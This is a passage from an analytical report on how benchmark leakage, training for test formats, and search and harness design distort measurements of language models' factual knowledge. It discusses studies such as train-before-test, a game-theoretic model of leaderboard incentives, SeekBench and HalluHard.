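*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports larger effects on about 100 MMLU questions. Six models scored 5.1 points lower on average when the questions were reworded, and 7.0 points lower when they described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its score rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with how the researchers ran or graded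 it. Indirect descriptions also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it.

In the same study, two detection methods gave very different contamination rates. A web search flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, while asking models to fill in a removed word or a removed wrong answer option flagged 72.5% of them. The higher figure is probably a large overestimate, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

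Leaked questions could therefore plausibly inflate scores on old, public multiple-choice tests by a few points. That is enough to change the order of models with similar scores, but it cannot explain most of the difference between weak and strong models.

### Public and private questions in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions in AA-Omniscience and keeps the rest private. If models had learned the public questions from leaked copies, they should score higher on those. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

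This is good evidence that leaks had not generally inflated scores on the public questions. If leaks had turned wrong answers into right ones on 5% of those questions, a typical model's net score on them would have been 10 points higher, because each change removes a one-point penalty and adds a point.

However, the company had dropped the 600 questions it published with the original version, so the public questions in v1.1 had presumably just been published. If so, models released before then would have had no public copies to learn from, and the close match mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. That match is a useful baseline, because a gap between later models' scores on the two sets would be a sign of leaks.

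The averages could also hide a leak to a single model. If one model gained 15 points on the public questions, the average over 86 models would rise by less than 0.2 points, and the correlation would hardly change. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still allows a typical model's public score to differ by about 3 points from the score predicted from its private one. Comparing a suspected model's public and private scores would be a better check.

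The comparison also cannot detect anything that raises both scores equally. For example, a developer could have stored the private questions when Artificial Analysis sent them to the developer's models, or trained those models on similar questions.

### Answers found during the test

Search agents can find leaked answers online even when their training data is not contaminated. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents and recorded the pages they retrieved. The agents found copies of the test on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2–4% of those in GPQA.

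To check whether agents do well on these questions simply because they are easy, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the leaks added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam and less than 0.2 points on SimpleQA.

Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. When the researchers limited searches to pages published before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, so later pages on other sites may have helped too. However, search agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

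*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on some medical tests. The table shows how often Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answer to a test question, and how accurate the agent was with and without search.

| Test | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
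| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

On the hardest tests, most of the benefit of search must have come from something other than leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, but the agent retrieved the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, excluding the questions with retrieved answers lowers the agent's accuracy from 87.3% to 84.9%. The leaks inflated its score by about 2.4 points, assuming that those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest.

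Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, based on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions where the search results contained no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have raised its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The two groups of questions probably also differed in difficulty.

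An agent can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and already scored 97% without it.

Wang and colleagues also count it as leakage when an agent finds the article a question was based on. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, but in a factual test that allows search, the agent is supposed to find such sources. Han and colleagues use a better definition for such tests. They count a page as a leak only if its clues come from the test itself.

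### What the remedies cost

Keeping test questions private makes it much harder to train on them. But if a tester sends the questions to a developer's servers, the tester has to trust the developer not to use them. A sealed test avoids this by running the model where the questions are kept. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Organisations contribute unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores.

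The programme is still small. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases as capacity allows. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so they measure little of a model's general factual knowledge. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on other data. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part have to hand over their models.

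Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. Researchers found many of the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing private tests with a trusted third party, which would allow some checking but give one more organisation access to the questions.

Test makers can let everyone inspect newly written questions, but the questions are new to models only until the next generation trains on them. Test makers then have to pay for more questions and for checking them. Replacing questions also makes old and new scores harder to compare, and questions about recent events favour models with newer training data.

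Forecasting questions, such as who will win an election next month, cannot leak in advance because their answers don't exist yet. But the tester has to wait for the results, and the score depends on judgement as well as knowledge, so an agent that knows fewer facts may score higher.

To avoid the wait, researchers sometimes ask about past events and use a search engine's date filter to limit the agent to pages from before the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) shows that these filters are unreliable. Pages retrieved through Google's filter revealed the answer to 41% of the questions, and those retrieved through DuckDuckGo's revealed 55%. A model that received the leaky pages had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 without leaks. On yes-or-no questions, answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so nearly all of the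 model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

Developers could also disclose how much of each test appears in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 models in 2024, only nine had enough public information to determine this overlap. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and results. The calculation costs a developer relatively little, but the result may embarrass the company by casting doubt on a high score. Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to adopt a standard method, but few did.

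Published overlap figures miss most reworded copies because the text searches behind them do. Open training data is more useful because outsiders can run better searches on it, as Spiesberger and colleagues did when they found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data. However, a developer that opens its training data also lets competitors use it.

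## Training for the form of the test

Keeping every question secret would not make scores fully comparable, because one model may have practised answering questions of the same type while another that knows just as much has not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task".

Developers train models for the form of the test in several ways. The pretraining text for Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 included example instructions and replies. StableLM 2's developer rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by trying different mixtures and comparing benchmark scores. None of this is cheating, and users want models that can answer questions. But it can make one model score higher than another that knows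 just as much.

### How practice raises a score

A tester can give a model a four-option question in two ways. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model sees all the options and has to name the letter of the right one. In a cloze prompt, it sees only the question, and the tester takes the option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model therefore does not have to connect an answer with a letter in a cloze prompt.

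Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test and guess the rest. The first is used to the format and scores 60 + 40 × 0.25, or 70%. The second picks a letter at random on half of the questions because it cannot handle the format. It scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 25, or 47.5%, which is 22.5 points lower only because it has had less practice with the format.

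Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram of four variables: whether a model is new, how much computation its pretraining used, how much it was trained on the test's task, and its score. In the diagram, newness affects the other three variables, because newer models tend to have more computation and more task training, and may also be better designed. Computation and task training each affect the score. Computation may also affect task training, since a larger body of text probably contains more questions and answers.

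Practice is therefore a confounder when the score is used to measure knowledge. The usual remedy is to compare models that had the same amount of practice, but nobody can observe that amount, because developers rarely publish their training data and it is unclear which parts of it would count as practice.

The researchers' solution is to give every model the same large dose of practice before the test, by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on questions of the same type. In a simplified form of their equations,

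score = effect of computation + *d* × newness + *g* × practice

After fine-tuning, the last term, for practice, is the same for every model, so any remaining difference between new and old models with equal computation must come from *d*. This works only if practice eventually stops helping, so that models with and without a head start end up at the same level.

### Fifty-six models before and after fine-tuning

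Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that produces a chatbot. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after, because around then developers began to report including benchmark or instruction data in pretraining.

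They estimated each model's pretraining computation, *C*, as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. They then fitted

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* marks the amount of computation at which models start to do better than chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

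The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points. On MMLU, models moved by 4.8 places in the ranking on average, and one moved by 16.

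The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. A second analysis, based on the causal diagram, estimated how much of the newer models' lead practice does not explain. The estimate was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. On GSM8K, the newer models could therefore still be up to about 6 points better or worse than the older ones for reasons other than practice.

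Developers can make progress even when newer models score no higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about as much pretraining computation as Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The two models perform about equally well, but Llama 3 8B takes far less computation to run.

Several newer models got worse when fine-tuned at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so the researchers lowered it for them. To check whether the settings favoured older models, they gave each newer model the learning rate that produced its best MMLU score and left the older models' settings unchanged. The difference between the two groups moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

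The pattern also held for 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the differences were 0.1 and 2.7 points.

### Producing the gap on purpose

If practice caused the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

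The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using their computation and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right only 52–53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The second check changed the format of the tests but not the models. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze prompts. The researchers rewrote them as multiple-choice tests and converted MMLU from multiple choice to cloze prompts. The table shows the difference in percentage points between newer and older models at equal computation.

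| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The newer models were therefore better at multiple choice, but there is no sign that they knew more for the same amount of computation. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should also have done better on cloze prompts.

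This is the study's most useful result for measuring knowledge. It involves no extra training on the cloze side, so it doesn't depend on how fine-tuning changes a model.

The adjustment was less successful on some harder tests. Fine-tuning only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. But on GPQA and MuSR, it reduced leads of about 1.5 points to nearly zero. The organisers of a public leaderboard had chosen these two tests partly because they thought the questions had not leaked, which shows that using unleaked questions doesn't prevent differences in how much models have practised for a test.

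Newer models may have kept a lead on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning because most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The experiment cannot rule out that newer models are also slightly better at these tests for other reasons.

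### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the adjustment into a general testing method. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on that test's training questions, which are separate from the scored questions. They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They wanted to know whether different tests would then rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

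τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

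The largest change the paper describes was in NQ-Open, which asks factual questions and requires written answers. Its average agreement with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. Before that, its ranking poorly predicted any other test's ranking, even though several of the others also test factual knowledge.

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang reports that fine-tuning also raised the share of variation in scores that a single underlying factor could explain, from 70% to 86%. Among Qwen models alone, the share reached 93%. The factor is closely related to pretraining computation. The largest models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a single factor would probably explain less of the variation among models of similar size.

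The tests might agree only because fine-tuning imposed the same order on the models every time. The researchers checked this using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. They used texts from 2025, newer than any of the models (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025, earlier version of the paper). For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order must largely have existed already. For instruction-tuned models τ was only 0.51, possibly because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text but better at tests.

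The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers excluded six tests on which fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

### Practice without a training set

Many tests have no training questions, so testers have to find a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

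Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the test's own questions, without using their answers. In the first stage, the model practises on one question with a known answer and learns what a response should look like. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and the training rewards the responses that match its most common answer.

The first stage can be essential. On a clinical test with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent, but only 25% were correct.

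Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were about 27 points higher on average than the base model's. After every model had the same practice, that lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained by distillation (learning from the responses of a stronger model), kept its advantage. This exception makes the other results more convincing, because a method that erased every difference between models would be useless for comparing them.

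The base version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.6% on MATH500, while a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After practice, the base version scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%. The base version could evidently do much more mathematics than its first score suggested. But part of the original gap may have a different cause, because the first two scores came from earlier papers and the last two from Wang and Heckel's own tests. The fine-tuned version's lower score after practice suggests that the test conditions differed.

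Besides teaching a format, the voting stage makes a model's answers more consistent. If a model gives the right answer in 16 of 32 attempts and various wrong answers in the others, the right answer is the most common one, so the training pushes the model's accuracy on that question from 50% towards 100%. If a wrong answer had been the most common, the training would have pushed accuracy towards zero. A base model may therefore catch up partly by becoming more consistent. On the behavioural reading of knowledge, consistency is part of what a test should measure, so the disappearance of the 27-point lead does not show that the original fine-tuning achieved nothing of value.

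Training on the test's questions could also make a model good at only those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

### Leaderboards as a game between developers

Developers have a reason to train for a test if a higher rank brings them users or publicity. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse this as a game in the ICML paper *Leaderboard Incentives*. The developers know the quality of one another's models, but the test maker does not. Each developer decides how much to spend on training for the test, and its payoff is the reward for its model's rank minus what it spent.

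The central question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose developer A has a better model than developer B, first place is worth 10 units more than second, and B can overtake A by spending 2 units.

1. If neither spends anything, B can gain 8 by spending 2 and taking first place.
2. A can then regain the lead by spending a little, and B can respond by spending more.
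3. Eventually B would have to spend more than 10 to lead. Second place pays the same however much B spends, so B does best to spend nothing.
4. A's spending is now wasted, because A would be first without it. A cuts its spending to zero, and B can again take the lead for 2.

No pair of choices is stable, and the general proof uses the same reasoning. In an equilibrium, the developer in last place must spend nothing, because its spending earns it nothing. The developer just above can then also stop spending, and so on up to first place. So the only possible equilibrium is for nobody to train for the test, and it breaks down if any developer can overtake the next model for less than the extra reward.

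Chen and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium must rank the models by quality. In their account, the main danger of a leaderboard is an endless contest, in which the ranking on a given day may depend on who trained for the test most recently. The danger is greatest when scores are close, as on saturated tests and on very hard tests where every model does badly.

Fine-tuning every model before the test can restore the equilibrium. The test maker needs to do enough of it that, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking,

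cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for its rank

Fine-tuning by the test maker works under three main assumptions about training for the test. A better model must score higher than a worse one after the same amount of training. Extra training must bring diminishing gains. The extra training a worse model needs to match a better one must not shrink as the target score rises. Each developer's costs must also rise at least in proportion to the amount of training. Under these conditions, the test maker's fine-tuning uses up the gains that would cost developers little and leaves only those that would cost them a lot.

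Chen and colleagues estimated the effect using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of common sense. When the models had no prior fine-tuning, 18 training steps were enough to change their ranking. After every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more. The second figure comes from curves fitted to training runs and is presumably a long extrapolation, so only its rough size matters.

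Far fewer than 3,000 steps may be enough to remove the incentive. Another example uses the two neighbouring models whose order is hardest to stabilise, and assumes that the developer of the lower-ranked one would gain as much by overtaking as 1,000 training steps cost. The researchers' formula then puts the requirement at about 4 steps, but it leaves out a constant factor, so this figure is also approximate.

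The game is simpler than real competition, in which developers do not know exactly how good their rivals' models are and chance error also affects ranks. The proof that no equilibrium exists covers only developers who each choose a definite amount of training. There may still be an equilibrium in which they choose the amount at random. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark? (2026)* considers leaderboards that combine several tests, where a developer can also choose which tests to train for. It treats the tests as voters and the models as candidates in an election that a developer can try to manipulate at a cost.

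The most doubtful assumption is that better models stay ahead at every level of training. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake a rival after enough fine-tuning if it learns faster. In that case, the models' order depends on how much fine-tuning the test maker chooses, and there is no single ranking by quality for the leaderboard to recover.

### Potential and performance

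Users of a released agent get its answers without any of this preparation. If the agent often misunderstands a format that its users need, the ordinary score correctly counts those failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their method as measuring a model's potential and recommend it alongside ordinary testing. The method suits a company that plans to fine-tune a base model for its own work. A hospital choosing a finished product should test that product as it is.

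A fine-tuned score is a limited measure even of potential. The benchmarks in the train-before-test study were mostly multiple choice, and most practical work is not. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds that base models' scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are only weakly related to their performance on open-ended tasks after further training. That result concerns scores before fine-tuning, but it is a reason to check whether rankings from multiple-choice tests hold for longer answers.

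Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Fine-tuning the models in the first study took about 10,000 hours on a high-end processor, while testing them took about 400. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long as testing alone, and that their own method took 6.6 times as long.

Limited access to fine-tuning is a larger problem. A tester can fine-tune an open model freely, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers make this difficult. A provider that does offer fine-tuning may also control the settings, so the tester cannot be sure that two companies' models were trained the same way. The method is therefore hardest to apply to the closed models that lead most rankings.

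The evidence comes from open models that are now old. The newest models in the 56-model study date from June 2024, and the 61 models in the train-before-test study all appeared before 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning helped the newer models in the first study very little, which suggests that they had little left to gain from more training on the test format. Today's leading models have probably had at least as much training on multiple-choice questions, so such training may explain little of the difference between their scores on multiple-choice tests. They could still differ in how much they were trained on newer formats, or in whether their training rewarded guessing.

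A tester who cannot fine-tune a model can ask the same questions in more than one format. If model A leads model B by 8 points with multiple choice but by 1 point when both write short answers, most of the lead probably comes from the format. If the models' probabilities are available, the tester can also use cloze prompts, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend for multiple-choice tests meant to measure knowledge.

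### Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge

Before fine-tuning, the older models in the 56-model study needed about 10²² operations of pretraining computation to do better than chance on MMLU. After practising on 64,000 examples, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A model that scores 25% on a four-option test may therefore know many of the answers. But the practice examples could also have produced this result by teaching the models some of the facts.

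How likely this is depends on the practice material. According to Wang and Heckel, the MMLU training data consist largely of reading-comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge. Such questions can teach a model how to choose a letter, but they will teach it few of the facts MMLU tests. The cloze results support the same conclusion, since the newer models' lead disappeared there without any fine-tuning.

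The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practising on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format. The older models may have caught up partly by learning in fine-tuning what the newer ones had learned in pretraining, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the models were equally capable before.

Train-before-test carries the same risk for knowledge tests, because it uses up to 50,000 training questions from the benchmark itself. A model that practises on thousands of medical exam questions may learn medicine from them. Zhang describes the method as showing which model learns best from the same starting point, which differs from how much each model already knew.

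Reinforcement learning without an answer key largely avoids this problem, because the model sees the right answer to only one question or, in the clinical test, to one case of each of the four diagnoses. On the clinical test, it raised accuracy from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B. The models can hardly have learned that much medicine from four cases, so they must have already had most of the necessary knowledge. However, the prompts included diagnostic criteria and the patient's test results, so the scores also depend on how well a model uses the information it is given.

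To separate the effect of practice from that of new knowledge on a test of factual recall, a tester could fine-tune the model on questions about invented people and places, with the answers given in an accompanying passage. The model would learn the format but no real facts that the test might ask about. If its score on real questions then rose, the gain would have to come from better use of what it already knew.

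## Agents that search and use tools

GPT-4o answered fewer than 40% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. A version that searches the web reached 90%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Most of the additional correct answers presumably came from web pages, so the second score measures the model, the search engine and the web together.

The combined score is the useful one for someone who will always have a working search engine, but it can hide large differences in what models know. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of Google's FACTS tests, reports scores of 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of memory, a gap of 25 points. On a separate test with search, they scored 77.7% and 73.2%, a gap of less than 5 points.

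### Two routes to the same score

An agent that cannot recall a fact can still answer correctly if it recognises the gap and searches, finds good evidence, and uses that evidence properly. Leaving out lucky guesses,

accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g* × *f* × *u*

Here *m* is the share of questions the agent answers from memory. For the rest, *g* is the chance that the agent recognises it doesn't know the answer and searches, *f* is the chance that the search finds good evidence, and *u* is the chance that the agent uses that evidence correctly.

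| Out of 100 questions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled from memory | 65 | 20 |
| Not recalled, but searched for | 20 | 75 |
| Good evidence found | 16 | 60 |
| Evidence used correctly | 12 | 57 |
| Total correct | 77 | 77 |

Agents A and B both find good evidence in 80% of their searches and score 77%. If the search engine goes down, A still scores 65%, but B scores only 20%. If only 40% of searches find good evidence, A scores 71% and B about 49%. If every search found good evidence, B would score 91% and A 80%. A tester can reveal this difference by running both agents with search switched off.

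Any step can be the weakest. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with search tools about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which makes models more likely to guess. An agent that guesses instead of recognising a gap in its knowledge may not search for the facts it most needs to look up.

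### Looking inside the search

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which grades an agent's steps as well as its answer. Experts labelled 190 traces, which are records of an agent's reasoning, searches and results. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 traces from seven question sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.73, compared with 0.81 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

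Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so the results say little about memory. They called evidence good if it was both clear and sufficient, and measured three things:

- Grounding is the share of reasoning steps whose factual claims all have direct support in the search results.
- Recovery is the share of traces that have reached good evidence by a given turn.
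- Calibrated answering means answering when the evidence is good and not before.

To score the last of these, they calculated a calibration error for each trace:

calibration error = sum over evidence levels of (share of turns at that level × |answer rate at that level − ideal rate|)

The ideal rate is 1 when the evidence is good and 0 otherwise.

The study compared a small Qwen model, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the answer key, unlike SimpleQA's F1.

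| Agent | F1 | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 33.5 | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Qwen with examples | 36.0 | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |

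The trained agents answered less often when they lacked good evidence. This caution was worthwhile, because their answers were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence but only 8.4% with poor evidence. Search-R1 was the most cautious, but it also gave no answer in many cases where it had the evidence it needed.

Grounding was worse after training. The untrained model with examples scored highest, at 0.27, while Search-R1 scored 0.08. Yet 63% of Search-R1's steps that summarised search results were grounded. Part of the problem is the grading rule, which counts a step as ungrounded if it contains a plan but no factual claim. Planning steps scored below 0.2 for every agent, so an agent that writes more of them will score lower.

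The calibration error also has a flaw, which may be why it differs so little between agents. The grader judged each result against the search query that produced it rather than the original question. If a question takes two searches, an agent is right to continue after a good first result, but the measure penalises it for not answering.

ASearcher had the best recovery and the highest F1. However, a trace also counts as recovered if its final answer is correct, so recovery and accuracy will necessarily be related. The agents' search habits are a better guide to this step. Refining a query or asking a follow-up led to good evidence fastest, while repeating the same query helped little.

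Shao and colleagues also had agents write answers from evidence that other agents had collected. The untrained model had an F1 score of 33.5 with its own evidence. Search-R1 scored 37.0 with that same evidence and 39.3 with its own. Of the 5.8-point difference between the two agents, about 3.5 points therefore came from using evidence better and 2.3 from collecting better evidence. The untrained model was better at searching than at answering, which final accuracy alone would not show.

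Even when evaluators read an agent's steps closely, they need a correct answer key. In one trace, an agent is asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The correct answer is Paddy Doherty, who won in 2011, the first year Channel 5 showed the programme. The agent finds that Jack Dee won in 2001, is unsure which series the question means, searches again and answers "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues call the answer correct and the extra searches unnecessary, although the answer was wrong and the agent had good reason to be unsure.

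### Citations that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests longer answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. Outside programming, the agent must cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge retrieves the source and counts the claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In programming, a response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

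The table gives the hallucination rates from February 2026, before the current generation of models.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

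These hallucination rates count true claims with misremembered citations, so they don't measure how often a model makes false statements. A model without search has to recall its sources as well as its facts. The judge is also imperfect. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with people 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 88% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim.

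Search corrected the models' references more reliably than the content attributed to them. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, though, about 46% of its claims cited a valid reference that did not support them. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

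### How search can add errors

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose by 2.1 points in law when it could search, and Claude's rose by 3.3 in programming. Both increases could be due to chance, since the differences would have standard errors of about 1.7 and 2.6 points even if every graded item were independent. But search did not help in these two cases the way it did elsewhere.

Search can do harm when an agent abandons a correct memory for a wrong or outdated page. Let *w* be the chance that search corrects an answer the agent would have got wrong, and *d* the chance that it spoils one the agent would have got right. Then

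change in accuracy = (1 − *m*)*w* − *md*

Suppose search corrects 40% of an agent's wrong answers (*w*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*d*). An agent that answers 30% of questions correctly without search then gains 26.5 points from using it. One that answers 90% correctly loses half a point, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. A strong model may therefore do better if it searches only when it is unsure, provided it can detect when it is unsure.

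Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, since the agent sees its earlier replies. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

### The same model in a different harness

A harness's step limit alone can change an agent's score. Suppose each search independently has a 40% chance of finding good evidence. An agent limited to three searches finds it 78% of the time, and one allowed six finds it 95% of the time. The gain would be smaller for an agent that keeps repeating the same query.

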